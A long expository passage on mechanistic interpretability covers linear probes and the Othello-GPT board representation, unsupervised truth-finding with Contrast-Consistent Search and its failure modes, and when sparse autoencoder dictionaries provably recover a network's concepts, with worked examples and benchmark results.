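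Information alone is a weak condition. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of a person who puts on prism glasses and at first may reach left for an object on the right. Their internal states still depend on what they see as closely as another person's do, so a measure of information can't show that anything is wrong. Information also doesn't determine what a state stands for. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. People usually call them edge detectors, but they also carry information about the patches. Likewise, an accurate probe for one concept is often a fairly accurate probe for several others.

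Definitions of carrying information vary in strictness. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that something is so only if, given suitable background conditions, the state makes it certain. On this definition, no state could carry false information, and a probe with 99% accuracy might not be enough to show that a state carries information. Other accounts require only that the state make the property more predictable, which fits probing better.

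Harding wants representation to explain why a system succeeds and misrepresentation to explain why it fails. *Representation in large language models* drops the misrepresentation condition because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything by itself. This disagreement makes little difference to someone interpreting a model, because the same edit tests for both use and misrepresentation.

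### The Othello board that a linear probe missed

Othello-GPT is the best-known case in which researchers had perfect labels and still looked for the wrong thing. Li and colleagues' linear probes for black and white did badly, so they concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially non-linear. Nanda and colleagues probed for "mine" and "yours" instead and found that the representation was linear.

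Simple algebra explains why the labels mattered so much. Write $m = 1$ for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and $m = -1$ for an opponent's disc. Write $t = 1$ if Black is about to move and $t = -1$ if White is. A disc is black when $m$ and $t$ are equal, so its colour is the product $mt$. A linear probe can compute only a weighted sum

$$am + bt + k$$

The scores of the two black cases, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), add up to $2k$, and so do the scores of the two white cases, (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The probe therefore can't give both black cases a positive score and both white cases a negative one, whatever weights it learns.

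A linear probe that cannot tell black discs from white can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of the total. If it got all of those right and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right 76.5% of the time. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes for black and white levelled off at 75%. The original labels should have worked on positions where Black is about to move, since "black" and "mine" then mean the same thing, but mixing both players' turns made a linear code look non-linear.

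A probe with a hidden layer can compute the product, so Li and colleagues' non-linear probe was probably converting "mine" and "yours" into colours. The probe succeeded, but they drew the wrong conclusion from it about the form of the representation. We can't judge the choice of labels separately from the choice of probe, because a more flexible probe will often succeed even with the wrong labels.

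Li and colleagues also edited the board by adjusting the activation in small steps until their non-linear probe output a different disc. They repeated this in several layers because the next layer tended to restore the original disc. The average number of errors in the predicted moves, judged against the new board, fell from 2.68 to 0.12. For boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so the network wasn't relying only on memorised positions.

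Nanda and colleagues' simpler edits worked about as well as the other team's, even though the two teams disagreed about how the network encodes the board. A successful edit shows that the network uses something the probe tracks, but not that the interpreter has described it correctly. The better evidence for "mine" and "yours" is that a simpler probe and a simpler edit work just as well, and that some of the network's attention heads, which bring in information from earlier moves, do so only from one player's moves.

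Nanda and colleagues then tested for a concept that nobody had labelled in the earlier work: whether the latest move had flipped a given disc. Linear probes found this too, with an F1 score of up to 0.97, and subtracting the "flipped" direction reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. They hadn't expected the network to encode this concept. They found it because they thought to test for it, and other directions could matter as much but have no obvious name.

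The board also doesn't explain everything the network does. If the network computed the board before the legal moves, the correct board should become readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, this order was sometimes reversed, increasingly so towards the end. Few squares are empty by then, so the network may be able to find legal moves with a shortcut. Edits to the board still worked in end games, leaving only 0.11 errors. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the network uses several circuits at once.

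*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the study with seven language models and again found that they learned the layout of the board, with similar features in each. In the paper, a world model is ideally a homomorphism, meaning that a move changes the model's internal board as it changes the real one. A probe can get nearly every square right without testing for this.

### Truth as a pattern of consistency

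Labels may be unavailable in the cases that matter most. If no human can answer a question, an interpreter can't train an ordinary probe on the right answers to find out what a model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, instead relied on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true. They expected few other features in a language model to follow this pattern.

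Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts with questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from each, one that ends in "Yes" and one that ends in "No". It records the model's activations for both. All the "Yes" texts share an obvious feature, which is that they end in "Yes", so CCS subtracts the average "Yes" activation from each of them and does the same for "No". It then trains a linear probe that turns an activation into a probability. Call the probabilities for the two texts $p^+$ and $p^-$. For each question, the loss is

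$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to about 1. The second is small if at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.01. The loss is 0 + 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.49 + 0.64 for the contradictory pair 0.9 and 0.8.

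The loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", because swapping all the answers leaves it nearly unchanged. Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, so their evaluation used labels to make this one choice. They describe how conjunctions could, in principle, be used to make it without labels.

CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten data sets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. In another test, the prompt included wrongly answered questions before the real one. One model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find the correct answer in a model's activations even when the model's output is wrong.

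### Alice's opinion

The target structure here has only two values and one operation, negation, which swaps them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this structure.

A probe can achieve zero loss by tracking an arbitrary feature, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. Suppose it outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ when the number is even, and 0 and 1 when it is odd. The two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero, so the loss is zero. A second theorem covers probes that aren't perfectly certain. If each probability $p$ is replaced with $1 - p$ wherever the probe's output differs from the arbitrary feature, the new probe tracks that feature. Its loss is the same as the original probe's under a version of the loss that treats high and low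 probabilities alike.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may be impossible to build from a linear function of the activations, and that training may never find them even if they exist. So they tested what training does find. They used film reviews that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, could sort into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance. Many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting points, now detected "Banana" and "Shed" perfectly. Two standard methods that don't use consistency mostly did the same: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and clustering.

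In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, which was positive or negative at random. All the unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and ignored the review. The information about the reviews was still there, since probes trained with labels worked well throughout.

Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong name for what the probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that each prompt contained both Alice's verdict and the proposed answer, so the probes might have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. Although the researchers had planted the distractor themselves, they couldn't be sure what the feature was.

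In another experiment, the prompt left out Alice's opinion on the text in question but included earlier examples in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always misclassified texts about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and clustering mostly gave the right answer, so the result depends on the method and, for CCS, on the probe's starting point.

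### Can the method be rescued?

Burns argued in a 2022 essay that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the truth. They concede that labels don't fully solve the problem, because a supervised probe learns what its trainers believe, and nobody has a settled way to establish what the model knows.

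The consistency term may not contribute much to CCS's accuracy. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7b with only one term of the loss at a time. On five data sets where CCS normally works well, the confidence term alone gave accuracies of 81% to 100%, while the consistency term alone gave 60% to 70%. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions in which activations vary a lot. Truth is often such a direction when the two texts differ in little else, but so is Alice's opinion if someone adds it to the texts.

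Schouten and Bloem propose looking for directions in which the two texts of each pair have opposite activations, relative to how much activations vary in that direction overall. This is an eigenvalue problem with an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the starting point. The solution also measures how well each direction fits. If several directions fit well, the data contain more than one feature that differs between the paired texts. Schouten and Bloem found this in the data sets on which CCS had been unreliable. An interpreter can check for this without labels, but she still has to decide which of the directions represents truth.

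Other methods try to remove the distractor. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) suggests grouping similar pairs and normalising each group separately, so that a feature shared by a whole group drops out. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches, without a probe, for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. The paper also gives an example where this can't work. If someone prefers all poems that mention the sun, and the model is asked only which poem is better, the method does no better than guessing. People's labels can also be consistent but inaccurate. When five annotators guessed whether a man or a woman had written a blog post, their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% correct.

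Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on less tidy data. Some methods used no labels, and others used labels only for an easy task, such as comparing the sizes of numbers. None was reliable. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted them by political leaning instead, and the only exceptions were combinations of many PCA directions. Distracting features did more harm when they were more prominent. On mathematics problems, adding a character who agreed with one of two solutions reduced most methods' accuracy by more than ten points, while changing the tense of a solution usually changed it by less than two.

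The methods also failed to distinguish questions that have an answer from questions that don't. When Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics problems with statements about what society ought to do, every method was about as confident about the statements as about the problems. These experiments used Llama 3.1 models from 2024, and truth might be more prominent in newer models. Canavan and colleagues noticed the failures because they had the right answers to compare with. On a question that no human can answer, a probe that had found political leaning instead of truth would give equally confident answers, and its loss would not reveal the mistake.

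## When does a feature dictionary provably recover the right concepts?

Contrast-Consistent Search failed because many features besides truth satisfied its consistency condition. A feature dictionary is also learned without labels, but it relies on sparsity instead. Under certain assumptions, the dictionary is identifiable, meaning that provably only one dictionary can reconstruct the activations sparsely, apart from changes in the order and scale of its features. If those assumptions hold for a real network, a dictionary that reconstructs its activations sparsely is the right one, apart from the same changes.

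### The objective and its assumptions

Written out with its constraints, the usual SAE objective is

$$\min_{z,\,d,\,b}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|b + \sum_j z_j d_j - x\big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j\Big] \quad \text{with } z_j \ge 0 \text{ and } \|d_j\| = 1$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over inputs. The directions must have length 1 because an SAE could otherwise double every direction and halve every strength, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Since strengths can't be negative, the two ends of a scale, such as hot and cold, may need a direction each. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, works this out for a single quantity and a small penalty. If the quantity is active less than half of the time, the best solution gives it one direction, and if it is active more often, two opposite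 ones. Two opposite features may therefore be halves of one concept.

Using this objective to find concepts involves four assumptions:

- Concepts add up. The activation for an Arabic sentence about a dog is the "Arabic" direction plus the "dog" direction, plus whatever else the sentence contains.
- Few concepts are active at once.
- Their directions are distinct enough that a few of them can't add up to the same activation as a few others.
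- Concepts vary independently enough. If two of them always occur together in the same proportion, their activations can't reveal that there are two.

Only the first two appear in the formula, and nothing in the training forces the others to be true.

### Axes turned by 45 degrees

Suppose a network has two neurons and encodes two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, one in each. Both are independent standard normal variables, so they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An interpreter who sees only the activations $(c_1, c_2)$ might propose different concepts, whose axes are turned by 45 degrees:

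$$u_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{c_2 - c_1}{\sqrt{2}}$$

$u_1$ and $u_2$ also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of $c_2$ minus half the variance of $c_1$, which is zero, and because they are jointly normal, they are independent. The activations are distributed the same way in every direction, so the rotated axes fit them exactly as well. Penalising the size of the numbers doesn't help either, because $|c_1| + |c_2|$ and $|u_1| + |u_2|$ both average about 1.6.

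Now suppose only one concept is active at a time. The activations form a cross, and a typical point is (3, 0). The original axes describe it with one nonzero number, 3, while the turned axes need two, 2.12 and −2.12, whose absolute values add up to 4.24. Sparsity now selects the original axes. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 directions on data shaped like a cross, only four directions were active, one for each arm.

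Independence can also remove the ambiguity, even without sparsity. If the two concepts are independent and each is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the activations fill a square. On the turned axes, a point at the far end of $u_1$ lies in a corner of the square, where $u_2$ must be zero, so $u_1$ and $u_2$ are not independent. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, recovers linearly mixed concepts by looking for axes on which they are independent, provided at most one concept is normally distributed. But it usually assumes there are no more concepts than neurons, and a network that uses superposition encodes more.

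Both solutions assume something about how the concepts are distributed. Some such assumption is unavoidable, and more data would not have helped with the round cloud. In 2019, Francesco Locatello and others published an impossibility result for methods that try to separate the underlying factors of unlabelled data. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues interpret this result to mean that such methods can work only if their built-in assumptions match the structure of the data.

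### Different concepts behind the same activations

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats finding concepts as finding a generative model, which consists of the probability of each concept and the probability of each activation given the concept. The interpreter must infer both from the resulting distribution of activations alone.

They give an example with just two possible activations, $u$ and $v$, each of which occurs half of the time. Two different models explain this:

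| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts and their probabilities | $a$ (3/4) and $b$ (1/4) | $c$ (1/2) and $d$ (1/2) |
| Activations they produce | $a$ gives $u$ two thirds of the time and $v$ otherwise; $b$ always gives $v$ | $c$ always gives $u$; $d$ always gives $v$ |
| What $u$ means | $a$ | $c$ |
| What $v$ means | $a$ or $b$, with equal probability | $d$ |

In the first model, the probability of $u$ is 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, as required. Both models give the same probability for each activation, but they differ in what the activations reveal about the concepts. An interpreter who accepts the second model will be certain of the concept whenever she sees $v$, but under the first she should give it a probability of only 1/2. This is because some of the variation in the first model comes from noise in how the network encodes concepts, while all of it in the second comes from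 the concepts themselves.

Squires and Ravikumar determine when a problem has only one answer by looking for all the ways to redefine the concepts without breaking an assumption. Some redefinitions fit the interpreter's assumptions about the concepts, and some fit her assumptions about how the concepts produce activations. Under some technical conditions, the concepts are identifiable if the only redefinitions that fit both sets of assumptions are trivial, such as a change of order. For the round cloud, the assumption that concepts add linearly permits any reversible linear change. Also assuming independence and equal variance leaves only rotations and reflections, and if the variables are normal, all of those remain possible, including the turn by 45 degrees.

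### The classical theorem

The same approach yields a classical uniqueness theorem for sparse coding, which Squires and Ravikumar adapt from work by Michal Aharon and others in 2006. Suppose that $x = Gc$, where each column of $G$ is the direction of one concept and at most $s$ entries of $c$ are non-zero. The spark of $G$ is the size of the smallest group of columns in which one is a weighted sum of the others. If

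$$\mathrm{spark}(G) > 2s$$

and every combination of $s$ concepts occurs with strengths that vary freely, then the distribution of activations determines the concepts up to order and scale.

The condition has a factor of 2 because an ambiguity involves two descriptions. If two different descriptions $c$ and $c'$ produced the same activation, then $G(c - c') = 0$, where $c - c'$ has at most $2s$ non-zero entries. Some set of at most $2s$ columns of $G$ would then be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

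Three directions in a plane, at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, have a spark of 3, because no two are parallel but all three are linearly dependent. If only one concept is active at a time, the spark exceeds 2 × 1, so the interpreter can recover three concepts from two neurons. The guarantee fails if two can be active together, because 3 is less than 2 × 2. For example, the point (2, 1) could be 2 units of the first direction and 1 of the third, or 1 unit of the first and about 1.41 of the second, since (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1).

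In a space with $n$ dimensions, any $n + 1$ directions are linearly dependent. The theorem therefore allows at most 256 active concepts in one of Othello-GPT's 512-dimensional activations, though it sets no such limit on the total number of concepts. An ordinary SAE doesn't enforce the spark condition, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply. Squires and Ravikumar suggest checking whether the trained dictionary meets the condition.

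### Atomic features

The classical theorem compares dictionaries of the same size and sparsity, but nobody knows how many concepts a language model encodes or how many are active at once. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, compare dictionaries that differ in both respects. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ directions, which they call atoms, and that for some fixed $\gamma > 0$

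$$\|Av\| \ge \gamma \|v\|$$

for every list of strengths $v$ with at most $2K$ non-zero entries, where the columns of $A$ are the atoms. This is a stricter version of the spark condition. It prevents small groups of atoms from being nearly dependent as well as exactly dependent.

Their Theorem 1 also requires richness. For every set of $K$ atoms, the inputs that activate only atoms in that set must have strengths that don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. If $K$ is 2 and the atoms are "tree" and "sidewalk", the points on a graph of the two strengths must not all lie on a finite number of lines through the origin. They would if every scene had equal amounts of both. Any finite collection of scenes also fails, because each scene is a single point and one line can cover it, so the condition has to concern all possible inputs and not just a data set.

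If these conditions hold, no other dictionary of the same kind can reproduce every activation exactly with fewer than $K$ active directions, and none of the same size can do so with $K$. A dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions can succeed only if it sometimes uses at least $2K$ of them at once. (The theorem doesn't exclude larger dictionaries that also use $K$ or more.)

Peng and colleagues illustrate the idea with a person who looks out of the window every day and sees a tree beside a sidewalk. Inventing the word "sidewalktree" would save a word in the dictionary and a word in each description. But richness ensures that trees also occur without sidewalks, and describing one would take two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one. The dictionary would then contain two words, as it did with "tree" and "sidewalk".

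The example also shows why the sparsest description may not be the conceptual one. Suppose the person has room for a third word and adds "sidewalktree" to "tree" and "sidewalk". Then each scene needs only one word. An SAE's penalty also favors this. If "tree" and "sidewalk" are perpendicular directions and both have strength 1, the penalty is 2 for using them separately and 1.41 for using a single combined direction. Peng and colleagues' conditions exclude this dictionary because its three directions are linearly dependent, but ordinary SAE training doesn't exclude it.

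### What a dictionary that is too small recovers

Theorem 1 is about exact reconstruction, but real dictionaries reconstruct activations only approximately and may contain far fewer directions than there are atoms. Peng and colleagues therefore also prove that a small dictionary still recovers the most common atoms, a result called the recovery principle.

Write $p_i$ for the share of inputs in which atom $i$ is active, and $T(m)$ for the sum of these shares over all atoms except the $m$ most common. A dictionary with $m$ directions recovers atom $i$ if

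$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. Here, recovery means that one of the directions points almost the same way as the atom and is active on almost the same inputs. In other words, an atom has to be common compared with everything the dictionary leaves out.

The guarantee can be weak. Suppose the $i$-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to $1/i^2$. Then $T(m)$ is roughly proportional to $1/m$, and the guarantee covers only the $\sqrt{m/C}$ most common atoms. If $C$ were 10, a dictionary of 100,000 directions would be guaranteed to contain only 100 atoms. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more, and Peng and colleagues suspect that the true limit is higher.

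The principle requires every input to activate exactly $K$ atoms. Each atom must sometimes be active without any particular other atom, and activation strengths must vary over their whole range. The dictionary must also use the right $K$ and come within a constant factor of the lowest possible error. Peng and colleagues provide machine-checked versions of their proofs, so any doubts should be about these conditions.

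None of this proves that atoms exist. Peng and colleagues admit that Theorem 1 could even count as evidence against atoms, because SAEs trained in slightly different ways find different features. They reply that dictionaries can differ in their rarer features and still share the most common ones. They use the recovery principle to predict which features different dictionaries should share, and they test these predictions on two models that turn texts into vectors.

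### Splitting and absorption

Richness fails whenever one concept implies another. Every labrador is a dog, so no input activates "labrador" without "dog". Researchers had already noticed two odd ways that SAEs handle such pairs, called feature splitting and feature absorption. In splitting, a small dictionary has one feature for a broad concept such as mathematics, and a larger dictionary replaces it with features for narrower concepts such as geometry and topology. In absorption, the broad feature remains but doesn't activate on some inputs that it should. For example, a feature for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because the dictionary also has a feature for that word.

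Dorrell shows that the SAE objective is enough to cause both effects, so they don't show that the network fails to encode the broad concept. If two features have directions at an angle $\theta$, then in the best solution $-\cos\theta$ must lie within the range of values that one feature's strength takes while the other is off. That strength is first rescaled so that its average is 0 and its lowest value is −1.

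Independent features satisfy this condition easily, because each can still be strong or weak while the other is off. But whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so its rescaled strength is always −1. The condition then becomes $-\cos\theta = -1$, so the two directions must be identical. A dictionary with one feature active on all dogs and a separate one active only on labradors can therefore never be the best solution.

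An SAE can avoid this by making the features mutually exclusive. If it has a feature for each breed and none for dogs in general, the broad concept has split. If it keeps a "dog" feature but uses it only for dogs that no other feature covers, the breed features have absorbed part of the concept. An interpreter who looked at the strongest examples of this feature might call it "dog" and never notice that it doesn't activate on labradors, which have their own feature.

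A concept without its own feature can still distort the dictionary. If the SAE has a "dog" feature but none for "labrador", the best "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. Adding the "dog" feature to an activation would then also make the network treat the animal as slightly more of a labrador.

### Does splitting stop?

According to Dorrell, this merging doesn't stop until the dictionary is enormous. If there are enough directions, the penalty is lowest when each activation has one direction pointing straight at it, for the same reason that "sidewalktree" had a lower penalty than two separate words. Activations can share a direction only if they lie on the same ray from the offset $b$, and those close enough to $b$ need none. Such a dictionary would be perfectly sparse but would explain nothing, because it would only list the data.

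Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion. Their example is a family of three concepts, "pet", "dog" and "cat". If the dictionary has one direction available for the family, it learns a mixture that is active for all pets. With two, it learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no single feature is active for all pets. With three, it can learn each concept separately, and "pet" returns. They prove a version of the recovery principle for families of this kind and report real features that disappeared and came back as the dictionary grew.

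The two results are compatible because they concern different objectives. Dorrell's penalty always favors a combined direction, even when there is room for separate ones. In Peng and colleagues' version, the dictionary may use $K$ directions without penalty, so merging "pet" and "dog" has no advantage if $K$ is large enough for both. If the interpreter chooses too small a $K$, merging becomes advantageous again. Peng and colleagues' conditions also rule out a dictionary that lists the data, but an SAE that only keeps the $K$ strongest features has no such safeguard.

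Even in the favourable case, their theorem guarantees only when the features are active, and not their directions. Suppose "dog" implies "pet", with strengths $z_d$ and $z_p$ and directions $a_d$ and $a_p$. Then for any positive number $\mu$,

$$z_p a_p + z_d a_d = (z_p + \mu z_d)\,a_p + z_d\,(a_d - \mu a_p)$$

The right-hand side has the same two features, active on the same inputs, but the "dog" direction has some "pet" subtracted from it. We can't tell from the data which version is correct. Either version works for detecting when the text mentions a dog, but removing "dog" from the model would give a different result with each.

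### Do trained SAEs find the best solution?

The theorems describe ideal solutions, and training may not reach them. Finding the best sparse description of an activation is hard even when the dictionary is known, because there are so many combinations of directions to try. An SAE's encoder just multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds an offset, and discards the small or negative results, without searching through combinations. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, suspect that this encoder is too simple to find the solutions that the classical theorems describe.

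They also prove that a reliable dictionary may not determine which features are active on an input. With some dictionaries, for any encoder that reconstructs the data to a given accuracy, there is another that is just as accurate but activates different features on some inputs. For example, two encoders could share the three directions in a plane and still describe (2, 1) differently. Two interpreters might therefore agree on what every feature means but disagree about which features are present in a sentence.

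The full condition requires directions to be distinct for every combination of features, but with 100,000 directions and 10 active at a time, there are more than 10<sup>43</sup> combinations, too many to check. Nelson and colleagues therefore check only the combinations that occur in the data. They prove that if these are varied enough, the weaker condition makes the strengths nearly identifiable, by which they mean that separate training runs would agree. This agreement is necessary for finding the true concepts but doesn't show that anyone has found them.

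Some evidence suggests that real SAEs behave like ideal ones in at least one respect. Dorrell tested his condition on an SAE trained on a middle layer of GPT-2 small, an early language model. None of about 14 million pairs of features violated it on text like the training data, but some did on code and on French and German Wikipedia, where one feature was sometimes active only when another was. The training objective would have discouraged this. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and an SAE could satisfy it while missing most of the concepts.

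### Each design finds the shapes it assumes

An SAE's encoder also limits which inputs can activate a feature. Hindupur and colleagues worked out these limits for three common designs. A ReLU SAE sets negative strengths to zero, and a JumpReLU SAE discards strengths below a threshold. In both, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest strengths. Its features compete, so their boundaries are more flexible, but it works best for concepts that differ in direction and need the same number of dimensions.

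Real concepts don't always have these shapes. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while truth may need only one. Flat boundaries also can't separate the onion-like position codes that some small recurrent networks use.

Hindupur and colleagues tested the SAE designs on artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, some clusters lay close to the centre, where no straight line could separate them from the rest. The best features of the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs identified an outer cluster perfectly, with an F1 score of 1, but never scored above 0.5 on an inner one. The TopK SAE scored about the same on inner and outer clusters, but not very high on either.

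Another test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, whose points varied in 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. The TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The interpreter has to choose a single $k$ for all the clusters, and a value that suited the simplest concept was far too small for the most complicated one. The other designs could use more features for the more complicated clusters.

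The researchers then built an SAE called SpaDE, which measures how far an activation is from a set of learned points instead of how far it extends in a set of directions. Its best features scored 1 on both the inner and outer clusters. On activations from DINOv2, a vision model, SpaDE had the best single-concept features for all ten image classes, and perfect ones for a few, such as French horns and gas pumps.

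These experiments somewhat favor SpaDE, because they treat concepts as separate clusters and SpaDE assumes that concepts are separated by distance. Hindupur and colleagues considered only concepts that exclude one another, whereas a sentence can be Arabic, polite and about a dog all at once. They recommend choosing a design to suit the shape of the concepts, and don't claim that SpaDE is best in general. But an interpreter looking for unknown concepts doesn't know their shape. If she tries only one design and finds nothing, a concept may still be there in a form the design can't isolate.

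Peng and colleagues think some curved shapes are compatible with atoms. They show that correlations between the strengths of ordinary linear features can produce a curved surface, and that small groups of their SAE features trace out such surfaces for dates and colours. If they are right, a circle of weekdays doesn't refute the theory, but no single feature corresponds to the concept, so the interpreter has to find the group.

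### Is there a complete set of true features?

All the theorems assume that some list of features generated the activations. This is true by construction for artificial data, but it may not be true for a trained network, even one in which researchers have found many individual directions. For example, the "mine" and "yours" directions in Othello-GPT show that the network encodes some concepts linearly, but not that everything it computes breaks down into such directions, each with one meaning.

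One difficulty is that concepts don't come in fixed units. "Dog" could be a single concept or a collection of breeds. A network that sees red, green and blue circles, squares and triangles might encode six features, three for colour and three for shape. A larger dictionary could instead learn nine, one for each coloured shape. Each of the nine would be easy to name, so an interpreter who judged features by that test would probably accept them all and might not realise that the network encodes colour and shape separately.

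Other features might have no meaning by themselves. A program that repeats a step ten times uses a counter to track the repetitions. The counter doesn't describe anything in the program's input or output, and can be understood only by knowing how the program uses it. A network could have similar internal variables, and an interpreter would learn very little about them from the texts that activate them most strongly.

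A system can also act on something it doesn't explicitly represent. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. He argued that explicit representations can't explain everything, because something has to use them, and the explanation would never end if using them always required further explicit representations. AlphaZero, for instance, chooses moves partly by searching through many possible continuations. It may choose a move because of the overall result of the search, without any activation that encodes the reason. A dictionary could then list every feature of the network correctly and still not explain why AlphaZero made the move.

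## How well do dictionaries recover concepts that are already known?

Nobody can list the true features of a trained network, but researchers can test whether a dictionary recovers features they already know. They train the dictionary without labels, as usual, then score what it found against labels they held back. The known features can be directions that they used to generate artificial activations, or concepts that a trained network very probably encodes.

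### 3,200 hidden directions

Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations with 100 entries each from 3,200 random directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, giving each the correct dictionary size and average number of active features. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch, so the number can vary between inputs. Matryoshka learns smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

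The recovery score of a true feature $f_i$ is its cosine similarity with the closest learned direction:

$$\mathrm{Recovery}(f_i) = \max_j \frac{f_i \cdot d_j}{\|f_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

A score of 1 means the two directions point the same way. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically score about 0.35, so a score above 0.8 is very unlikely to be luck.

In one version of the experiment, all features were equally common. In the other, the most common could be active on about 6% of inputs and the rarest on about three in a million, which is closer to what researchers see in real networks.

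| Design | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

In the first version, the data were enough to identify the correct dictionary. Any 100 of the random directions are linearly independent, so their spark (the size of the smallest linearly dependent set) is 101. That is far more than twice the number of active features, so the classical uniqueness theorem should apply. TopK's success shows that training can find the correct dictionary. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK's hard limit on active features leaves less room for alternative solutions. This is a little odd, because the number of active features in the data varies from input to input, which BatchTopK allows and TopK doesn't.

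The three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. With long-tailed frequencies, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered roughly five times as many features as the others. The recovered features were almost all among the most common. The most common 8% account for about 55% of all activity in this data, so a dictionary can reconstruct much of the data without learning the rest.

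Reconstruction provides some evidence of recovery. Korznikov and colleagues also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated features, and every design did better on both reconstruction and recovery when it could use 100 features at a time instead of 20. But comparing reconstruction between designs can mislead. BatchTopK with 100 active features explained 89.1% of the variance and TopK with 20 explained 89.7%, yet their average recovery scores were 0.489 and 0.644.

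The uniqueness theorems concern exact or nearly optimal reconstruction, so they don't cover a score of 71%. An experimenter can tell that this score is poor on artificial data, where she knows the true features would score 100%, but not on a real network, where she doesn't know the highest possible score.

TopK's lead may also be specific to this artificial data. On real language-model activations, versions of TopK with parts fixed at random values did nearly as well as the fully trained version.

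### Chess and Othello boards

An early test on trained networks used board games, where a short program can compute any property of the position. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained more than 500 SAEs on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a similar network that had learned chess from the text of 16 million human games. They scored the features against 768 chess properties, such as "white knight on f3", and 128 Othello properties.

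They used two measures. Coverage takes the best F1 score that any single feature achieves for each property, and averages these scores over all properties. For board reconstruction, they collected the features that were at least 95% precise for some property in 1,000 games. They then predicted the property whenever one of these features was active in 1,000 other games, and calculated the F1 score of the resulting boards. The best results were:

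| Measure | Linear probe | SAE, trained network | SAE, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.27 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

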